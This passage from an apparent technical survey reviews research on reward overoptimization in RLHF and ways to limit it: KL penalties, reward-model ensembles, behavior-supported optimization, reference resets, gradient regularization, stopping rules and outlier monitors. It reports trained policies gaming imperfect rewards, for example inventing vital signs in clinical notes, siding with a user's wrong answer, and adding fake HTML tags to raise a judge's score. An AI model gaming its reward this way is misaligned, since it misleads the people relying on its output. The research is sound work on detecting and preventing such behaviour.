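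With PPO and no KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 stopped the decline with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, stopping the decline took a penalty 20 times as strong (β = 0.2), and the policy ended with much less gold reward.

Coste and colleagues chose β for each method by the gold reward at the end of 3,000 PPO steps. For the single reward model, the best value was 0.01, at which the policy still overoptimized. So a penalty strong enough to prevent the decline lowered the final gold reward more than the decline did. This fits the 2022 result, because if the penalty only determines how far a policy moves along the gold–KL frontier, a strong one can stop it before the peak. The ensemble changed the reward itself, so it could move the frontier. They did not compare the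 ensemble with a small penalty to the best checkpoint of an unpenalized ensemble run, and the penalty may only have held the policy near that checkpoint.

Their KL values are also approximate. They averaged half the square of the log density ratio, which is close to the KL divergence only when the two policies are similar. For the policy that moved from 50/50 to 90/10 in the earlier two-response example, this estimate gives 0.29 nats, while the true KL is 0.37.

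Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less, a single reward model with three output layers. The experiments used a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.3 billion parameters each and a gold reward model of 6.7 billion, with three seeds per method. Under ordinary PPO, the gold reward again rose and then fell, and using the model with three output layers reduced this problem.

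### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how often they do, using human preference data instead of labels from a gold model. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), and fine-tuned each version five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. Some ensembles combined models with different pretraining, and others combined models that differed only in fine-tuning, as in Coste and colleagues' study.

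The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Their scores agreed much less on the outputs of a trained policy, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. A reward model can therefore be accurate on ordinary test data and still be unreliable on the outputs that the trained policy produces.

The gold measure was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human preferences. To check for shared errors, the researchers also had PaLM-2-Large, a language model that had not seen the preference data, compare responses directly. They trained policies at a range of penalty strengths, each for a fixed number of steps chosen to roughly reach convergence. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining gave the best trade-off between reward and KL, followed by ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and then single models.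 The larger reward model's scores still sometimes fell as the KL rose, mostly with single models. The PaLM-2 comparisons showed more of this decline.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found changes in the trained models' outputs that no ensemble corrected. When they trained dialogue assistants to be helpful, the share of answers in list form rose to about half, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

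This explains much of the difference from the more optimistic result of Coste and colleagues. The studies' plots also differ, because Coste and colleagues followed each run as its KL grew, while Eisenstein and colleagues plotted one finished policy for each penalty strength. Eisenstein and colleagues argued that a policy partway through training may earn less reward than is possible at its KL, so longer training with a suitable penalty could find a better policy. That is true of the proxy reward, but in the 2022 experiment the extra proxy reward did not raise the gold reward. Eisenstein and colleagues did not compare early-stopped policies with finished ones in their plots, so their results do not show whether human data would change that finding.

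### Limits on reward and on unfamiliar text

A developer could also limit the proxy reward directly. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, Constrained PPO, for training with several reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each reward model has a threshold beyond which a higher score is no longer useful. Training keeps the policy's scores from exceeding these thresholds while minimizing its KL divergence.

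With a single reward model, setting a reward threshold is, in the ideal case, equivalent to choosing β, since the policy that reaches a given average proxy reward at the lowest KL is also the best policy under some KL penalty. Thresholds give more control when there are several reward models, because training can stop increasing one reward at its threshold and continue increasing the others. The developer still needs some gold measurements to find the thresholds.

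Dai and colleagues object that neither a KL penalty nor a reward threshold depends on where the reward model is accurate. Their alternative, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), limits the policy to text resembling the reward model's training data. A language model learns to predict the next token in that data, and a token counts as unsupported in any context where the model gives it zero probability. A real network rarely outputs an exact zero, so implementations need a small cutoff. During reinforcement learning, the value function assigns every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the other values unchanged.

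A single token can show how BSPO differs from a KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy and the model of the training data both give a token a probability of 1%. A policy that raises this to 99% has a KL of 4.5 nats from the reference policy, but BSPO does not penalize the change because the token is supported. If both instead give the token a probability of one in ten million and the policy raises it to 1%, the KL is only about 0.1 nats, but BSPO would treat the token as unsupported and push its probability back down.

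To check whether support predicts the proxy's accuracy, the researchers collected responses generated during training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of the comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.10% when they contained unsupported ones. The researchers also proved that an idealized form of BSPO keeps improving the policy until it reaches the best one that uses only supported tokens.

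In this proof, "best" means best according to the proxy reward, and the proxy was still wrong on about a quarter of the supported comparisons. Support also depends on single tokens, while many of the failures in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues involve overuse of ordinary tokens. If 8% of the training responses are lists, then lists are supported, and BSPO doesn't prevent a policy from writing them half the time.

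Dai and colleagues report that BSPO outperformed their baselines, but an outside test gave mixed results. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote their own version because they found no public code. They measured how often the gold model scored a policy's response above a reference response. On Reddit summaries, this win rate was higher with BSPO than with ordinary training under a KL penalty for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy (40.4% versus 21.0%) and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy (78.3% versus 66.9%). It was lower with BSPO for two larger policies (50.0% versus 63.6% and 63.1% versus 89.9%), although each of these BSPO results came from a single run.

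The same paper tested uncertainty-weighted ensembles of three smaller reward models. The ensembles did worse than the ordinary baseline in all four summarization experiments and better in both experiments on general instructions. The reward models' small size may explain part of the weak result, but for the 1-billion-parameter policy, the ensemble did not improve with larger reward models.

### Discounting fragile scores

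Ono and colleagues proposed a method that needs neither extra reward models nor the reward model's training data. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out some of GRPO's normalization, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, so if an advantage has the wrong sign, the update changes that response's probability in the wrong direction.

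The researchers asked how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped. The final layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features by a list of weights. If h is the response's feature vector and h̄ is the group's average, the smallest change in the weights that reverses the sign is

Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how much error to allow for. Suppose one response has an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 1 from the average features, while another has an advantage of 1.0 and a distance of 5. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.2. With ε = 0.25, the multipliers are 0.5 and −0.25, so the adjusted advantages are 0.25 and −0.25. Training therefore makes the higher-scoring response less probable, because its score depends on unusual features and a small change in the reward model would change the sign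 of its advantage.

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on Reddit summaries, SignCert-PO, which changes how the policy uses the reward, had a win rate of 60.0%, against 21.0% for ordinary Dr. GRPO. Even with ideal early stopping, Dr. GRPO would have had a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO had at the end of training. Dr. GRPO's gold reward peaked at around 100 nats and then fell. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed with both methods at β = 0.001.

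The baseline may have been weak, however. Ono and colleagues tried β at 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, with nothing between 0.01 and 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper with three of the same authors, used values from 0.03 to 0.08 on the same task, with a policy of the same size and the same gold model. Its ordinary GRPO baseline reached a win rate of 62.2%, slightly more than SignCert-PO. The comparison is rough, because that paper trained its reward model on 278,496 comparisons and Ono and colleagues used about 116,000. But some of SignCert-PO's 39-point gain could come from a poorly chosen β in the baseline. The gains were also smaller in most of the other experiments. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, SignCert-PO and the baseline were about equal, at 66.0% and 66.9%.

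### Resetting the reference policy

A fixed penalty always pulls the policy back towards its starting point. With reference resets, the developer trains for a number of steps, makes the current policy the new reference policy, and continues. On paper, this is the same as using a weaker penalty from the start. The best policy in the first stage is the original reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). The second stage multiplies that policy by exp(r/β) again, and after k stages the result is

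π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(k × r(x, y)/β)

which is the best policy for a single penalty of β/k. In the three-response example, a stage at β = 2 gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.46 and 0.19. A second stage gives 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, exactly as β = 1 does without a reset.

In practice, the two procedures gave different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares them on Reddit summaries, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The researchers tuned β separately for each method. For the smallest Pythia policy, they tried six values without resets and five larger values, from 0.2 to 0.4, with resets.

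| Policy | Win rate with a fixed reference | Win rate with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They also checked the equivalence directly. Five stages at β = 0.3 should match a single run at β = 0.06. Around the point where theory predicts a match, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. In another test, they kept the original reference policy and lowered β from stage to stage, so that each stage had the same optimum as the corresponding stage with resets. This did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

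The theory describes where training would end if every stage reached its optimum. Real runs stop before that point, and two policies can have the same proxy reward while relying on different errors in the reward model. The path of training can therefore affect quality even when two procedures have the same ideal endpoint.

Extra steps were not always harmful in these experiments, which bears on the guess by Gao and colleagues that penalized runs exploit the reward model further because they take more steps. Runs with resets also take many more steps, and more steps between resets generally improved the gold reward at a given KL.

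These results are consistent with the 2022 experiment, which kept the reference policy fixed, but they rule out the broader claim that no KL penalty can improve the frontier. The benefit may be specific to training against a reward model, since resets made little difference with DPO. The DPO win rate changed from 45.9% to 45.5% for the smallest Pythia policy and from 71.6% to 73.4% for the larger Qwen policy.

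### Flat regions of the reward

The researchers attribute the benefit of resets to what happens late in each stage. After the proxy reward levels off, the gradient, which determines the direction and size of the next update, keeps shrinking. The policy moves to a flatter region, where small changes in its parameters have little effect on the reward. The reward model's predictions also agree better with the gold model's in this region.

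Their argument for why flatness should help assumes that similar responses have similar true quality. If the proxy gives two similar responses very different scores, it must be exaggerating the difference. A policy in a sharp region produces many such pairs. Suppose the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most 0.5, but the proxy scores differ by more than 2 for 10% of the policy's pairs. Their bound then implies that the proxy's average prediction loss is at least 0.013 above that of the true reward.

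The bound holds in only one direction. A reward model that overrates every list may be both flat and wrong, and the paper acknowledges that its method could lead a policy into such a region. The link from flat parameters to accurate rewards also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens.

Gradient regularization directly favors flat regions, without a reference policy, by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the reward objective. To estimate the effect of this term, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two.

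The researchers tested this on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback. GPT-4.1 Nano, an OpenAI model, labeled the comparisons and judged the final responses. All the reinforcement learning runs used early stopping, based on the win rate during training.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
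| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, but the comparison between the second and third rows matters more for the 2022 result. The best checkpoint with a KL penalty beat the best one without it by 4 to 9 percentage points. The two should have been about equal if penalized and unpenalized runs followed the same gold–KL frontier. Among the studies covered here, this is the most direct evidence that a KL penalty and early stopping are not interchangeable.

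PPO's clipping could explain the difference in results. The unpenalized runs of Gao and colleagues still had it. The AlpacaFarm runs made only one update per batch, so the policy being updated was always the one that had generated the responses, and clipping had no effect. Removing the KL penalty therefore removed more of the restraint on the policy than it had in 2022. The penalty may be useful only when clipping isn't already slowing the policy, though nobody in these studies varied the two together.

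The evidence is also thin. The penalized result is the best of several values of β (five for the two smaller models, two for the largest), while the unpenalized result comes from a single setting. When the researchers repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including the reward model, the win rate with a KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, a wider spread than the difference between using a penalty and not using one.

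### Training without a penalty on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used for mathematics and some other tasks where a program can compare the model's answer with a known correct one. GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but several developers have since dropped it for these tasks, including the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they did so to let the policy move further from its starting model, because the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. The Kimi K2 team kept the penalty to keep training stable.

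A program that checks final answers applies the same rule to familiar and unfamiliar responses, so its accuracy, unlike a learned reward model's, does not depend on how the policy changes. If the proxy reward is the gold reward, overoptimization cannot occur, and a weaker penalty always allows a better ideal policy. In that case, the penalty could still preserve fluency or variety, but it no longer protects the policy from errors in the reward.

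The same paper compares two kinds of reward for training Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One reward came from a program that checked the answer. The other came from a judge, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The KL penalty had β = 0.05, which the researchers did not tune for this task. The table gives true accuracy on test problems at the end of training.

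| Reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer checker | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the answer checker, the penalty lowered accuracy by 8 points for the smaller policy and made little difference for the larger one. With the judge, the larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty and was 55.5% with one. Policies trained without regularization learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's score even for wrong answers. So access to the correct answer does not make a reward reliable if a language model still has to interpret the response. These results are from the end of training, however. In the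 run the researchers plotted for the smaller policy, accuracy without regularization peaked early and then fell, so stopping sooner would have avoided some of the damage.

The 8-point loss with the answer checker is larger than the theoretical optimum would suggest. If the starting model solves a problem 3% of the time, a policy that always solves it must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/0.03) = 3.5 nats from the starting model. At β = 0.05, the penalty for 3.5 nats is 0.18 reward points, while a correct answer earned up to 2. The best penalized policy would therefore solve such a problem almost every time. The loss more likely came from slower or less direct training than from a lower optimum, so this is another case where the path of training affects the result.

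Even a reward computed by fixed rules can differ from what the developer wants. On GSM8K, a policy could earn up to 3 points for format, more than it could earn for a correct answer. Without regularization, the smaller policy earned more format points but solved fewer problems than with gradient regularization.

A related problem appeared on MATH, a harder dataset, when the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy without a penalty. Accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest group kept rising, to 16.2%. The researchers did not test a KL penalty on this dataset, so it is unknown whether one would also have prevented the loss on hard questions.

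## How to choose the stopping point

A developer who stops optimization early has to decide which checkpoint to keep. In the experiments described so far, researchers could see where the gold reward peaked, but a developer training a real assistant has only the proxy reward. A KL budget from an earlier project is also unreliable, because the KL at which gold reward peaks varies so much between reward models.

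### Why the proxy and the true reward part

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain the decline geometrically. They studied Markov decision processes, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. Every policy has an occupancy measure, which lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If the frequencies are treated as coordinates, each policy is a point in space and each reward function is a direction. A policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

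If each policy is plotted by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction, and if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises as well. Eventually the policy reaches a face, because no frequency can fall below zero. After that it can only move along the surface in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

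A made-up two-dimensional example shows when this happens. The proxy reward increases fastest straight up, and the true reward increases fastest 30° to the right of that. The policy climbs until it hits a ceiling that rises to the left at an angle φ above horizontal. Each unit of movement up along the ceiling then raises the proxy by sin φ and changes the true reward by sin(φ − 30°). Where the ceiling is steep, with φ = 60°, the proxy gains 0.87 per unit and the true reward gains 0.50. Further up, where the slope is only 20°, the proxy still gains 0.34 but the true reward loses 0.17.

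### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In the example, the true reward starts to fall when φ drops below 30°, which is when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin 30°. Karwowski and colleagues proved a general version. Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. The rule is to stop as soon as

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

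No true reward within the angle θ can be falling while the ratio is above this threshold, but at least one would fall once the ratio drops below it. If training follows the steepest path, the ratio never increases, so the rule picks the checkpoint with the best worst-case result for these rewards.

The rule resembles a KL penalty, which also stops the policy once moving further adds too little proxy reward. The rule's threshold comes from a belief about how wrong the proxy is, whereas developers usually find the KL coefficient β by trial and error.

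Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, random networks of states and a cliff that the agent had to avoid. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It gave up less when the angle θ was small. The rule stops early enough to prevent a fall for every true reward within θ of the proxy, although most of them would have kept rising. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

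The guarantee also depends on the angle θ. If the developer underestimates it, the result can be as bad as optimizing without any limit. A developer who has some evaluations of the true reward could estimate θ from them. Applying the rule to a language model would be harder, because the occupancy measure has an entry for every possible response and the developer would have to estimate distances between occupancy measures from samples. The experiments included no language models. The researchers also suggest treating the threshold as a sign that the reward model needs more data, and training could continue once the reward model is updated.

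### How much optimization a dataset supports

Aouad and colleagues asked how the KL budget should grow with the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, there is a large pool of possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses without knowing their rewards. The developer has M comparisons, collected before the prompt arrives, and may move at most K nats from the reference policy. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain in gold reward satisfies

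gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K follows from a standard inequality. The average of any quantity f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the second. Let f be t times the response's reward above the mean, for some positive number t. The reference policy ignores rewards, so under it the average of exp(f) is at most exp(t²σ²/2), and

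t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the right-hand side, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). Mroueh's upper bound on the proxy reward has the same form.

The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At best, the developer picks the highest-reward response among about 2pM candidates. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which gives the second limit. (The extra 1 covers the option of falling back on a response that nobody compared.)

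A developer can come close to this limit. With M comparisons, the developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. The policy then draws about e^K of the suitable ones at random and returns the highest-ranked, with a KL divergence of at most K nats. For large budgets, the gain approaches σ × √(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The same scaling holds when labelers make random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

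The useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 nats (ln 10).

| Comparisons × p | Useful budget (nats) | Most the policy can gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.90σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.45σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.94σ |

Under the construction that nearly reaches the limit, ten times the data adds only half as much, about 1.15 nats.

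These figures are not KL settings for PPO. Ono and colleagues' comparisons would support at most 12.4 nats even if p were 1, yet the gold reward under ordinary Dr. GRPO peaked at around 100 nats. This doesn't contradict the bound, which limits the gain but not the KL at which an inefficient optimizer reaches it. Nobody knows p for real prompts. At most, the theory indicates how a budget that worked with one dataset should change for a larger one.

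In the construction, the proxy is the best estimate of the gold reward that the comparisons allow, so optimizing it harder never lowers the average gold reward. The gain stops growing past the useful budget, but that point does not mark the start of a decline. With a real reward model that has systematic errors, further optimization can lower the average gold reward.

### The test of the data law

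Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from conversations on a public chatbot-comparison site, generated 600 responses to each with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and used the gold model to label 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, adding whole prompts as the dataset grew. They then applied best-of-N with each proxy to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

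For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. So additional data has sharply diminishing returns, as the theory predicts. But a line in log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √(log M) departs from a straight line in log M by about 4% of its total change. With clean labels and the two larger proxies, statistical tests did favor √(log M).

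The fits cover the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurs, so they do not test the rule that each tenfold increase in data supports 2.3 more nats. The largest N corresponds to only 8 nats. The researchers did not train any policies. Besides using best-of-N, they reweighted the sampled responses by exp(reward/β) to imitate the ideal penalized policy, so the results leave out any effects of the training path. The theory assumes that gold rewards for individual prompts are normally distributed, and the law fitted even though they were somewhat skewed.

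### Warning signs during training

Without a reliable formula, developers can watch for signs that the policy has begun to exploit the reward model. For example, they can score the policy's outputs with a second reward model that is not used in training, as Bai and colleagues did. This check misses any error that both models share, such as a preference for lists.

Fresh human labels don't have this problem but cost much more. At about 800 comparisons per checkpoint, ten checkpoints would require 8,000. But the developer doesn't have to find the exact peak if the gold-reward curve is as broad near the top as in the earlier example. With DPO, quality can peak early in training, so the checks would have to start early.

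Outlier detection needs no labels during training. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers (128 in their best setting) and computes the score from those. Training penalizes the model for keeping information that does not help predict people's preferences, such as length. They then compared the compressed forms of responses from before and after reinforcement learning. Most of the trained policy's responses lay close to the starting model's, but some were far away. GPT-4, following guidelines that described excessive caution, off-topic answers and repetition, judged most of these outliers to be overoptimized.

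One proposed stopping rule uses an index to track outliers among the policy's responses. The responses are grouped into clusters, and each cluster adds to the index its number of responses times the distance from its center to the nearest response of the starting model. If 1,000 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 100. If 100 of them move into a separate cluster at a distance of 5, it rises to 590. In a run on prompts about helpfulness with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The rule stops training when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes, so a steady climb would never trigger it.

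The alarm is also somewhat delayed, as Miao and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The alarm does not work with the internal features of an ordinary reward model, where outliers are often normal responses. A developer can still train against an ordinary reward model and use the compressed one only as a monitor, as in the run above.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a statistical test. They measure how far each response lies from the average of the starting model's responses, relative to how widely those responses spread in each direction. A response counts as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting model's own responses would lie that far away. They tested this with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fifteen datasets. With an ordinary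 reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, and GPT-4's ratings of the policies fell late in training. Human judgments would be a stronger check, since GPT-4 both rated the policies and identified the overoptimized responses.

An outlier alarm, like BSPO's test for unsupported tokens, also cannot detect the overuse of something ordinary, such as lists.

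The 2025 paper also subtracts the distance from the reward during training. When GPT-4 compared this version with a KL penalty on the same reward model, it won 51% to 62% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 13% to 17%. The results were much closer on harmlessness prompts. But when training directly reduces the distance, a low share of outliers is no longer independent evidence that the policy is sound.

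Another possible signal is the policy's score on separate benchmark tasks. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a scheduler for shared training platforms that ends a run when these scores indicate overoptimization. In a simulation that mixed healthy and overoptimized runs, the scheduler stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimized. That 98% would fall to about 83% if the ratio of overoptimized to healthy runs were a tenth as large. The scheduler has not yet been tested on records of real training runs, where benchmark scores may also miss the qualities that the reward model was meant to capture.

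### Choosing which responses to label

A developer with a small budget for expert labels could use it to correct the proxy before the final training run, instead of to decide when to stop. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied this approach for proxies such as a language-model judge. Developers usually have experts label a sample of the current model's responses, then correct the judge where it disagrees with them. But if the judge overrates a kind of response that makes up 3% of the model's output, a sample of eight misses it 78% of the time. Training on the judge then makes such responses common.

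The researchers measure the harm by how far the final policy falls short, on the KL-penalized objective, of a policy trained on the true reward. They proved that

shortfall ≤ (coverage factor × variance of the remaining error) / (2β)

where the variance is over the distribution from which the developer draws responses to label. The coverage factor compares that distribution with a range of policies between the one trained on the corrected judge and the one trained on the true reward. It is the largest ratio between a response's probability under any of these policies and its chance of being drawn for labeling.

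The developer does not know the true reward, so the researchers assume that it lies within a certain distance of the judge. Each reward within that distance has its own best policy. The researchers take the highest probability that any of these policies gives each response, then scale the results to add up to one, which gives the envelope distribution. This distribution has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor. The ratio of a response's highest probability to its envelope probability is the same for every response, so lowering it for one means drawing another less often, which raises the ratio for that other response.

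For instance, suppose a model gives a wrong answer 3% of the time. Among the best policies for plausible rewards, the probability of that wrong answer goes up to 90%, and the probability of the right answer goes up to 98%. Sampling from the model gives a coverage factor of 0.90/0.03 = 30. Sampling from the envelope gives wrong and right answers in the ratio 90 to 98, so 48% of the labels go to wrong answers and the coverage factor is 1.88.

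To draw from the envelope, the developer lets a policy overoptimize against the uncorrected judge and generates responses from that policy. A filter can keep any response but is more likely to keep the less probable ones. Experts label the responses that remain, and the developer then corrects the judge and trains the original model again. Iterated RLHF also collects labels on the outputs of optimized policies, but each round requires more labels and another training run.

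In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge rewarded notes that listed vital signs, even invented ones. Only 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for experts, labeled eight notes for each method, and a related model used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The researchers then trained the note-writing model with DPO.

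| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with the original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the final notes were hardly better than the original model's. The results are averages over three random seeds, and a physician might disagree with GPT-5.6 Terra about the notes' quality.

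The other experiment restricted a 27-billion-parameter model to two answers per trivia question, the correct one and a wrong one the user had said they believed. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and the ideal policy under this judge at β = 0.25 was wrong 37.7% of the time. After 256 labels, the error rate was 2.1% when the labels were drawn from the envelope, but still above 33% when they were drawn from the original model. Labeling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model, a ratio of about 31. This is close to the 32 that the researchers' theory predicts from the 3.1% error rate.

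Dandapanthula and colleagues found that labeling responses from the overoptimized policy was not enough when the judge overrated several kinds of bad response to different degrees. The policy's less probable responses also needed extra weight, because the most overrated kind dominates its output, and once the developer has corrected that error, training can shift the policy toward the next most overrated kind. The method still relies on a guess about how far the judge is from the true reward, which developers usually cannot verify, just as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues relies on a guess about the angle between the proxy and true rewards.

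## What a limit on divergence guarantees when the reward model is wrong

Developers who use a KL penalty usually have no estimate of how wrong the proxy is, and they count on closeness to the reference policy to limit the damage. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that a small KL divergence guarantees nothing if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proved that a small chi-squared divergence does limit the damage. How much it does so depends on how well the proxy tracks the true reward among the reference policy's responses.

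### Extreme errors at almost no KL

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if P(error > x) falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x increases, which means that e^(sx) × P(error > x) grows without limit for every positive s. Lognormal and power-law distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

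A heavy tail in the proxy reward lets a policy gain a lot of reward for very little KL. Choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and scale the other responses down to make room. If the average reward was zero, the high scores raise it by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

A policy can raise its average proxy reward by c by moving a probability of about c/t onto outputs with reward above t. For large t, this requires a KL divergence of about (c/t) × log(1/P(reward > t)), where P is the probability under the reference policy. As t increases, c/t shrinks and the logarithm grows. With an exponential tail, where P(reward > t) = e^(−at), the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the required KL approaches a × c nats and is proportional to the gain. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly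 than t, and the required KL approaches zero. For any desired gain in proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy therefore achieves that gain within the limit.

For example, suppose that errors above one million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference policy, and that the trained policy raises this to 10⁻³. The density ratio of these responses is 10¹⁵, and the KL divergence is

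0.001 × ln(10¹⁵) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) = 0.0345 − 0.0010 = 0.0335 nats

The average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000 points. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the true reward does not change. At β = 0.05, the penalty is less than 0.002 points, and β would have to be about 30,000 for the penalty to cancel the gain in proxy reward. If the proxy's scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy could gain at most 0.26 points at the same KL.

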